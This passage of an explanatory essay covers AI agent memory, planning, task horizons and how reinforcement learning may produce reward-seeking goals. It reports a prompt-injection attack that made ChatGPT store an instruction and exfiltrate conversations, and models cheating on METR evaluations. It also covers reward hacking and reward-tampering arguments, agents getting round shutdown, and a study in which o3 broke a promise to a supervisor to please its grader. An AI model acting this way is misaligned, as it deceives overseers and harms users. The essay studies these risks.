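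The two assessments differ in how much a zero lowers the overall score. With equal weights, a system that can't retain anything new loses only 10 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also uses geometric means, which multiply scores together, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a related criticism of the equal weighting and complains that models use long inputs or retrieved documents "to fake persistence".

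Whether notes count as real memory depends on what the memory is for. A man with amnesia can use notes to get to the dentist, and an agent with good notes can pursue a project for months. But notes preserve facts better than skills. A violinist who forgot every practice session wouldn't improve much by reading a diary of those sessions.

A model probably needs changes to its weights to learn skills from experience, and researchers have had some success with this. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes about a passage, then trained it on those notes. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33% before. However, it got worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it has been a known problem in neural networks for decades.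 In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and colleagues at Google try to reduce it by letting different parts of a network change at different speeds, which is close to what Sejnowski suggested for long conversations.

Stored notes can change how an agent behaves over time, and even form a kind of habit, without any change to the model's weights. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied agents that save records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones later. When a new task resembled an old one, the agents tended to do much the same as before. If the old record contained a mistake, they often repeated it and saved the result as a new record, so mistakes could build up.

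Notes can also keep a project going. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) simulated a town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a store of memories. They gave a café owner named Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited other characters, some passed on the news, and five turned up at the right time. Software kept putting the intention and the relevant memories back into the model's input. Without that, the characters would have forgotten the party after one exchange.

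The goal in a note can even come from a stranger. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could get ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations, including those in new sessions, to a server he controlled. OpenAI has since blocked that way of sending the data.

### Planning in the network, in writing and in outside software

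*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a small but clear case of planning inside a network. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Without planning, the model might have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme.

To find out, the researchers broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable things such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green". These interventions matter most, because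 a feature can be active without affecting what the model writes. However, the plan extended only seven words ahead.

Writing a plan down helps when the plan is long. A model that produces written reasoning can list the steps, try the first, find that it fails and revise the list, while still being able to refer to everything it has tried. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on puzzles that require rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. The best ordinary language model solved 63% of the puzzles, while OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98%. When the researchers disguised the same puzzles by giving the moves misleading names, no ordinary model solved more than about 5%, but o1-preview still solved 53%.

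Outside software can also do part of the planning. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a game where the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps in the usual way, it solved 4% of the games. The researchers then wrote a program that prompted GPT-4 to propose several next steps and rate each one, and continued with only the best five. With this program, GPT-4 solved 74%. The network was the same both times, so the improvement came from the program's search.

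It is therefore hard to say whether language models can plan without specifying the kind of planning. One kind can also replace another. For example, a separate program did the trying and backtracking for GPT-4, but models now do much of this in their own written reasoning because developers trained them to.

### How long a task a model can complete

Rhymes and number games are short tasks, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how models do on longer ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes half the time.

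METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the model to a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

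P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. A company that needs reliable results should therefore care more about the shorter figure.

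METR's older tasks became too easy for the best models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

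The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

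A long time horizon is some evidence of planning and of memory within a session, but it doesn't measure either one separately. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its mistakes will complete a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A model could therefore lengthen its horizon by making fewer mistakes or noticing more of them, without planning any further ahead. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

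Cheating also makes the measure less reliable. METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

These tasks also differ greatly from ordinary jobs. METR's original tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result. Its November update added some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at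 real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

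Current models seem able to carry a well-defined project through many steps, but they seem much weaker when part of the job is working out what is worth doing. That weakness matters for agents that start work on their own.

### What starts an agent

In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal assistants called Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that the user bought a few weeks ago and that is now $300 cheaper. An agent could handle this with a loop of six steps:

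1. **Trigger.** Something causes the scaffold to call the model. It might be a message from the user, a timer or an event such as a new email.
2. **Read memory.** The scaffold adds stored notes to the model's input, including what the user paid and where.
3. **Plan.** The model outputs a plan to check the current price and, if it is lower, to look up the shop's price-match policy.
4. **Act.** The model outputs a command to open the shop's website, and the scaffold runs it.
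5. **Observe.** The scaffold adds the contents of the web page to the model's input. The model plans and acts again, perhaps many times, until it has drafted a refund request for the user to approve.
6. **Store.** The scaffold saves a note that the request is waiting for approval, so that the next run doesn't start another one.

The model produces the plan, the commands and usually the wording of the notes. Ordinary software does the rest, including starting the loop. Because the steps are separate, people can inspect or block each one, and some researchers want to use this separation to build safer systems.

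Until recently, a person nearly always started an AI agent's tasks. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI says that users started all of the agent's tasks, but that in future it should do things without being asked. Later that year, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, which researches topics for a user and presents the results each day. VentureBeat reported that users could guide what it covered. ChatGPT Work, a later product, can start a task at a set time or when a particular event occurs, according to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*.

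Dots go further, because the user doesn't have to specify the task in advance. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that an agent with no assigned task looks for ways to help. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication for his work, his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) writes that he already had AI tools that could read his documents and calendar and automate recurring tasks, and at first he struggled to see what was new. After a few days he decided the difference was between holding conversations with an assistant and giving it responsibilities.

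Who started the run, who set the general purpose and who chose the particular task are separate questions. In the invoice case, software started the run, and OpenAI and the user had set the general purpose of being helpful to him. But nobody had told the agent to look for an unpaid bill, so the model chose that task based on what it found in his accounts. An agent that can use a scheduling tool can also schedule its own next run, so a person has to start only the first one.

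A system that needs a timer arguably isn't starting anything itself. The professor with auto-activation deficit answered when his neurologist asked him a question, and nobody would say he had regained his initiative if an alarm clock had prompted him instead. Healthy people also rely on triggers, including hunger and alarm clocks, but many of their triggers come from their own needs, which is why Sejnowski's item on goals also mentions the brain areas that regulate energy and sleep. A simple machine can imitate this too. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and few people would conclude that it wants electricity. A system may be able to start work while everyone is asleep even if its trigger doesn't reflect a desire.

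OpenAI limits what a Dot can do when nobody is watching. While a Dot is looking for ways to help, it can read the user's apps but can't send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect the user's accounts have to pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. The user is often an approver on the scale of autonomy levels. These limits are product settings, so OpenAI or a competitor could loosen them without changing the model.

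### One booking with three set-ups

Suppose Ana tells an assistant on Monday that she needs to be in Vienna from 12 to 14 May. She will pay up to €200 for a return flight and doesn't want to leave before eight in the morning.

The assistant suggests comparing nearby airports and checking again in a few days. On Thursday, Ana opens a new chat and types "Is it cheaper yet?" The assistant has no memory of the earlier chat, so it cannot tell what "it" is. Ana has to remember the goal, and the assistant does nothing until she writes to it.

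**Memory.** This time, the software saves a note on Monday: "return flight to Vienna, 12–14 May, up to €200, not before 8 a.m." On Thursday it adds the note to the model's input, and the assistant replies that Ana is waiting for a fare under €200 and suggests where to look, but it can't look for one itself. If Ana forgets about the trip, the note will stay in the database and have no effect.

**Memory, tools and a timer.** Now a timer calls the model every six hours with the note and a tool for searching fares. At two o'clock on Saturday morning, the search finds a €184 flight that leaves at 9.40. The model outputs a command to book it. Purchases need approval, so the scaffold holds the command and sends Ana a message. She approves it at breakfast, and the software pays. The model then records the booking in a new note, and the software cancels the timer.

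The weights are the same in all three cases, and none of the extra parts is unusual. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords and that some users in the United States can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

The last set-up could go wrong if Ana has approved in advance any suitable fare up to €200 and the note about the booking fails to save. At eight o'clock the timer calls the model again. The old note still gives the goal, the fare is still €184, and the agent buys a second ticket. It would do the same at two in the afternoon. The agent keeps buying tickets because a line in a database is out of date, although from the outside it looks determined to get Ana to Vienna.

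### A limit of the model or of the product

One way to find out why an AI system can't do something is to keep the weights fixed, add the missing part and see whether the ability appears. In the booking example, the lack of memory and the lack of initiative are both limits of the product. The same is true of GPT-4's trouble with the number game, most of which disappeared when researchers added a search program.

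Notes and timers don't remove other limits, which are in the model itself. Notes can give a model new facts but not much new skill. A timer would have let the models that designed useless evaluations for METR produce more of them overnight, but it wouldn't have made the evaluations any better.

Each part also helps only if the model can use it well. In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which put GPT-4 in a loop with stored notes, web search and a goal from the user. It had nearly everything in the six-step loop and became famous within weeks, but users found that it often repeated itself and didn't finish tasks. A loop and some notes weren't enough to make an autonomous agent in 2023 because the model wasn't capable enough. Similar loops work far better now, largely because newer models make fewer mistakes and recover from more of them.

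The boundary between model and product is open to argument. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that relying on something doesn't make it part of your mind. If Clark and Chalmers are right, we should ask about the whole system, and a system with good notes has a memory. Their critics' view implies that the model still has none, but the system can do the same tasks under either view.

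A developer usually has to train a model to give it a new skill, but a small team can add notes, tools and a timer in an afternoon. A safety test of a chatbot with none of these additions therefore gives only weak evidence about the same model inside an agent that has them all.

The boundary also matters when deciding whether a goal is the model's own. OpenAI could replace the model behind Ana's assistant with a newer one overnight, and the search for her flight would continue because the new model would read the same note. Deleting the note would stop the search, even if the model stayed the same. Her goal is therefore in the note rather than in the model. A goal of the model's own would have to be in its weights, and only training could have put it there.

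## How training can give a text predictor goals

Training changes a network's weights to improve its score on some measure, called the training objective. The trained network isn't necessarily trying to get a good score. Similarly, a breeder who selects greyhounds for speed gets fast dogs, but the dogs want to catch the hare.

### Training objectives and goals

The objective in pretraining is to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next in the training text. Software computes a number called the loss,

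loss = −ln P(actual next token | all earlier tokens),

and averages it over the text. If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.5 after "To be or not to", the loss for that token is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is only about 0.11. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this on more text. The network doesn't receive the loss as an input, and normally nothing computes it when a person uses the finished model.

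A language model with the goal of a low loss would probably write strangely. For example, it could repeat one word forever to make its own text easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't encourage this, because the training text already exists. The model's predictions don't change which token comes next, so it can reduce the loss only by predicting better, not by changing the world to fit its predictions.

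Evolution is the best-known example of a process producing goals that differ from its objective. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But Soares (2023) points out in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that people ended up wanting things like good food and the admiration of their friends, and later invented birth control.

An agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended even if they choose exactly the right training objective, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earned a reward in a video game only when it collected a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end anyway. Going to the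 end had always earned the same reward as going for the coin, so training didn't favour the intended goal.

Some theorists hold that every goal can be expressed as maximising a reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this the reward hypothesis and count it among the assumptions that have shaped their field. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns how a designer can express a goal, and it doesn't imply that a system trained on a reward has that reward as its goal.

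### Acting out other people's aims

Pretraining teaches a model a great deal about goals, though it doesn't push the model to seek a low loss. People wrote most of the training text, and representing what a writer wants lowers the loss by helping the model predict what comes next. Suppose the text is a letter from a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. A model that has learned only which words are common in letters can predict some of it, but one that has also learned what the tenant wants can predict that the next paragraph may mention photographs of the clean flat or threaten legal action.

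When the model generates text, it can use the same knowledge to continue the tenant's campaign. Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model trained on human writing imitates agents, and that the text in its input tends to evoke a particular kind of person, or persona. Even if the text doesn't mention the persona's goal, the model may infer one that fits and output words that further it. Some personas might use deception to try to protect themselves or increase their freedom.

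A model that is only acting out a goal can still do harm if software carries out its commands. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and this is harmless because the result is only text. But if an agent's output includes a command to delete a file, the scaffold runs it whether the model was imitating a careful engineer or a guilty one trying to destroy evidence.

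Developers use post-training to make the model behave like a helpful assistant across as many inputs as possible. Bengio and colleagues don't think this is reliable, because users have repeatedly found prompts that bring out other behaviour and no developer can anticipate every situation. They also doubt that imitation would limit a model to human abilities, because the model learns from the writing of very many people, can use fast search tools, and can work with many copies of itself.

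Imitation alone, though, gives a model many goals to act out and little reason to stick to any of them. If the input changes from the tenant's letter to the landlord's reply, the model will argue just as well for keeping the deposit. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean the internal features a model uses to simulate personas, without claiming that the model feels desire. These features influence which tokens the model outputs, so training that rewards certain outputs may also strengthen the motivations behind them.

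### Rewarding results

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model's outputs affect what happens next. A coding model might try to fix the same bug many times. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores the attempts, and training makes the outputs in high-scoring attempts more likely. Attempts in which the model notices an error and tries another approach tend to score better than those in which it gives up. Training therefore selects for policies (ways of choosing actions in different situations) that steer towards a result.

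A case with two strategies shows how the selection works. Suppose a model uses strategy A with probability p and strategy B otherwise, and that their average scores are a and b. The model's expected score is

J = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Let θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of using A. The standard method, called policy gradient, changes θ in proportion to how steeply J rises with it, which is

dJ/dθ = p × (1 − p) × (a − b).

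If strategy A scores 0.9 on average and strategy B scores 0.6, the push towards A is 0.075 when the model uses both equally often. When the model uses A only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.003, or 25 times weaker. A strategy that the model never tries gets no push, however well it would have scored. If both strategies score the same, training doesn't favour either of them, even if one involves a goal that the developers would strongly object to.

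Training can strengthen patterns that aren't goals. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as a rule that moves a cleaning robot's arm whenever rubbish appears near the centre of the robot's view. A pattern gains influence if it leads to reward. A coding model that reliably passes its tests might have learned a collection of habits, such as running the tests after each edit. It might instead have learned to aim for working code, or for whatever the grader approves. All three lead to the same behaviour until something unusual happens, such as a mistake in the tests.

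It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning creates new behavior and how much it only selects from what the model already learned by imitation. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that a model's patterns of reasoning kept fairly stable success rates during training, and that performance improved mainly because the model used the better ones more often. This fits the idea that imitation supplies the patterns and reward selects among them. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* objects that strong training can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which we wouldn't expect if training only selected among human-like personas. Perhaps training mostly selects at first, and strategies that no person would use appear as developers train for longer.

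The reward itself can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to make deadly diseases less common, which it could achieve by killing everything that might catch one. They also retell an apocryphal story about a factory that had a quota for the number of nails, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to total weight, it made a few enormous ones. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it tends to get worse as a system gets better at finding loopholes.

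The most alarming argument from Bengio and colleagues is that an AI could take control of its own reward. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a full-grown grizzly can take the fish. Similarly, an AI that understood its own training might realise that each reward was a number in a computer's memory. If it wanted as much reward as possible, its best plan would be to control that memory and stop people from switching it off. They cite a proof that, under fairly mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward tampers with the reward in this way.

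The proof concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. As the formula shows, training strengthens only behavior the model has tried, and developers would presumably prevent tampering during training. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that a capable system could work out later that tampering would increase its reward. Their reply holds only if the system already cares about reward. The bear wanted fish before it was trained, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with no obvious desire for a high number in a computer's memory. The argument therefore depends on whether training can teach a model to pursue high scores for their own sake.

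### Testing whether a model aims at its grader

This is hard to test because a model that aims to satisfy its grader will do what the developers intended whenever the grader rewards that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues got round the problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about their graders. If a driver turns round when told that the hotel is on the other side of town, we can infer that the driver was heading for the hotel. Similarly, if a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, that behaviour depended on the grader.

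They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high scores purely through good habits isn't reward-seeking in this sense.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences as fact. They didn't just put the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise it as a test and behave accordingly. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't simply copy behaviour from them.

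An early version of the experiment failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model might likewise follow a grader's preference because it infers that users share that preference.

So the final design set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

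gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the opposite),

where R is how often the model uses style f. If the gap is positive, the model sides with the grader. The styles were trivial ones, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better. Other comparisons replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law. As a check, the researchers took three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

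They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little.

In another test, which involved honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the opposite.

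| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about doubled the odds that the earlier version would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the later version by about 68. The later version had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the striking result is the drop to 9%. It became mostly honest after it was given documents in which the grader rewards honesty, although in the same documents OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

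Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. Learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in general.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like a goal of satisfying the grader. The goal was not in the prompt, and in the honesty test it could override a promise. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so the numbers don't measure how a released product behaves. Most of the tests involved code, and a model might seek reward there but not in ordinary conversation. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding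 further changes to its weights.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. That would be consistent with the trend in o3, but nobody can confirm it without testing more models.

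### Varied training and general strategies

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

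Training on many kinds of task can favor general strategies over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a developer has 10,000 practice runs. If they all use one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can earn a reward in every run, as can a general strategy. If the developer divides the runs equally among 100 kinds of task, each trick can earn a reward in only 100 runs, while a general strategy can still earn one in all 10,000. This assumes that what the model learns about the strategy on one task carries over to the others. For example, "use the quadratic formula" doesn't help with writing a legal summary, but "work out what the grader checks for and provide it" could help with almost any graded task.

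An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if a model rarely thinks about reward at first. In the toy model, each tenfold drop in the initial probability of thinking about reward multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

However, "work out what the user wants and do it" is just as general as reward-seeking. If the grader always rewarded exactly what users wanted, the two strategies would score the same and, by the formula for two strategies, training wouldn't favour either. Reward-seeking gains an advantage whenever the grader makes a mistake that a model can exploit, such as approving code that only looks correct. Varied training therefore favours general strategies, and grading errors help determine which general strategy it favours most. More varied training may also bring more of these errors,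 because it is hard to write a reliable grader for every kind of task.

### Long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that ability and wanting are even more closely connected. In 2023, people said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had predicted goal-driven AI should change their minds. Soares replied that the models also couldn't do long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this inability and their not wanting much were more or less the same fact.

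He first defines wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long real-world tasks involve surprises that no one can fully plan for. To finish such a task, a system must keep returning to the same target, because it would rarely finish if it changed targets after every surprise. A system that keeps returning to a target wants it in the behaviourist sense. Soares thinks it would be at least extremely surprising if AI became good at long tasks without also showing more of this behaviour.

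He adds that the target could differ from what the developers trained for or what the user asked for. It could be a mix of things that happened to correlate with success in training, as people's desires happened to correlate with having children. A system skilled at getting around obstacles to its target may also try to get around an attempt to shut it down.

Models have since become much better at long tasks, so by Soares's definition they want things more strongly than they used to, at least while they are working. Whether this supports his worry about shutdown depends on whose target a model is pursuing and how long it keeps pursuing it.

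Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, made the main objection in the comments on Soares's essay. A system that is good at finding actions that would achieve X might be equally good at finding actions that would achieve Y. In that case, a person can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. He pointed out that language models could already propose ways round obstacles in 2023, so they already had wants if that ability counts as wanting. But arguments about dangerous AI are usually about wants that people can't control or even detect. Christiano accused Soares of using a weak definition of wanting to establish that a system has wants, then drawing conclusions that need a stronger one.

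Another commenter replied that control shouldn't be part of the definition of wanting, since a system can want something whether or not its owners can change it. On that view, long tasks do require wanting, and how easily people can see and change what a system wants is a separate question. This seems right, but it allows that a system could persist at a long task while people can still change its goal, which is most of what Christiano needs. A removals firm, for example, will struggle with a customer's piano for hours but stop at once if the customer decides to keep it, because the firm is pursuing the customer's goal.

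Persistence within a task also needn't carry over to other tasks. A coding agent that tries nine ways to fix a bug may make no attempt to fix it the next day, when someone asks it to plan a holiday. But training could give the agent a general habit of getting round obstacles, a skill that could serve any goal. This habit is dangerous if the agent treats a user's refusal as another obstacle, like an error message. Developers can reward agents for stopping when told to, but an agent that has learned to seek reward might then stop only when it expects the grader to approve.

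Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same discussion that people can divide long work into short steps. Someone with a six-month project could ask a model at each step what to do next. They could also train the model by having a person review each hour of work and rate how much it seemed to help the project. The model would then have little reason to care about the result in six months, and would be more likely to aim for actions that the reviewer will think are good. Greenblatt compared this to a corporation, which can achieve long-term goals even though many of its employees are mostly trying to satisfy their bosses. Another commenter objected that the employees still want something, and Greenblatt answered that their wants may not extend very far into the future.

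This is a good reply to the claim that long tasks require long-term wants. The project as a whole still keeps returning to its target, but partly because of a plan or a manager outside the model. The drawback is that the system might do worse than one trained on final results, because a reviewer may not recognise a clever step that helps only months later. Greenblatt accepted that this loss might be large, but noted that training on long-term results is expensive too. Some work, such as difficult debugging, is also hard to divide. A model that aims to please an hourly reviewer also has a short-term version of the goal that Højmark and colleagues measured.

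Christiano expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that usually goes with it. He thought other factors mattered more than the length of the tasks. The o3 results and the prediction about varied training fit this account better than Soares's, because the o3 tests varied the amount of reinforcement learning and didn't depend on long tasks.

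### Whether reasoning and desire will stay apart

Better reasoning does not necessarily bring desire with it. A model can become a better predictor without becoming more inclined to pursue a goal of its own, and a system can complete long tasks using goals that a user gives it one at a time. But developers now get much of their progress in reasoning from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for reaching results. This training therefore also selects for behaviour directed at a goal, which is sometimes a high score.

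It isn't safe to assume that reasoning and desire will stay separate under current training methods. The most direct evidence comes from one company's models, and researchers did not find the effect in Olmo 3, which suggests that it depends on details of the training. If so, developers may be able to prevent it, and some are trying to build systems that learn to reason without being rewarded for results in the world. The later version of o3 had a disposition that came from its weights, appeared without anyone asking for it and affected many tasks. This is close to a desire in the sense of a lasting state that disposes a system to bring something about. It may be a desire only in a thin sense, however, if the model has no stake in the outcome.

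## Whether a language model's goals are its own

The later version of o3 tended to side with its grader, although nobody had asked it to. Whether pleasing the grader was the model's own goal depends on what "own" means, and philosophers who disagree about language models often mean different things by it. There are three main possibilities:

1. A goal is a system's own if attributing the goal to the system is the best way to explain its behaviour.
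2. A goal is a system's own if something inside the system represents the goal and causes the behaviour.
3. A goal is a system's own if it originates in the system, or if achieving it matters to the system.

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light. We can predict this by saying that it is trying to reach the light, although it bends only because the shaded side of its stem grows faster. A night guard at a warehouse does have a goal in mind, and he gets up to check a door because he means to keep people out. But the goal came from his employer, and he may not care whether anyone steals the boxes. A person can also come to care about a goal that came from someone else, as when a woman whose parents pushed her into medicine ends up caring about it more than they do.

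### Goals that explain behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the system will work as its designer intended, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but they can assume it wants to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen.

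Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. He was willing to say this even of a thermostat, in a minimal sense. His view is a form of interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view doesn't require consciousness or even intelligence.

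One question is whether language models only pass on what human authors meant, as a library does. It is hard to explain in this way how a chatbot can make up a name for something new and keep using it, because no earlier author gave that name its meaning. An interpretationist can explain the name's meaning by saying that the chatbot intends to refer to the thing.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the design stance is enough for a hammer, but that neither it nor the physical stance is much help to someone trying to get useful answers from a language model. This is true of most conversations, but the design stance explains some errors better than the intentional stance does. A model that miscounts the letters in a word probably does so because it receives tokens instead of letters, not because of anything it wants.

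If a chatbot has desires, an interpretationist can try to identify them by comparing the behaviour that different desires would lead to. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take this approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. Suppose a user shares a business plan that has a serious flaw. A chatbot that wanted to help would point out the flaw, while one that wanted to please would praise the plan. One reply is weak evidence, but the pattern over thousands of conversations could favour one of these hypotheses.

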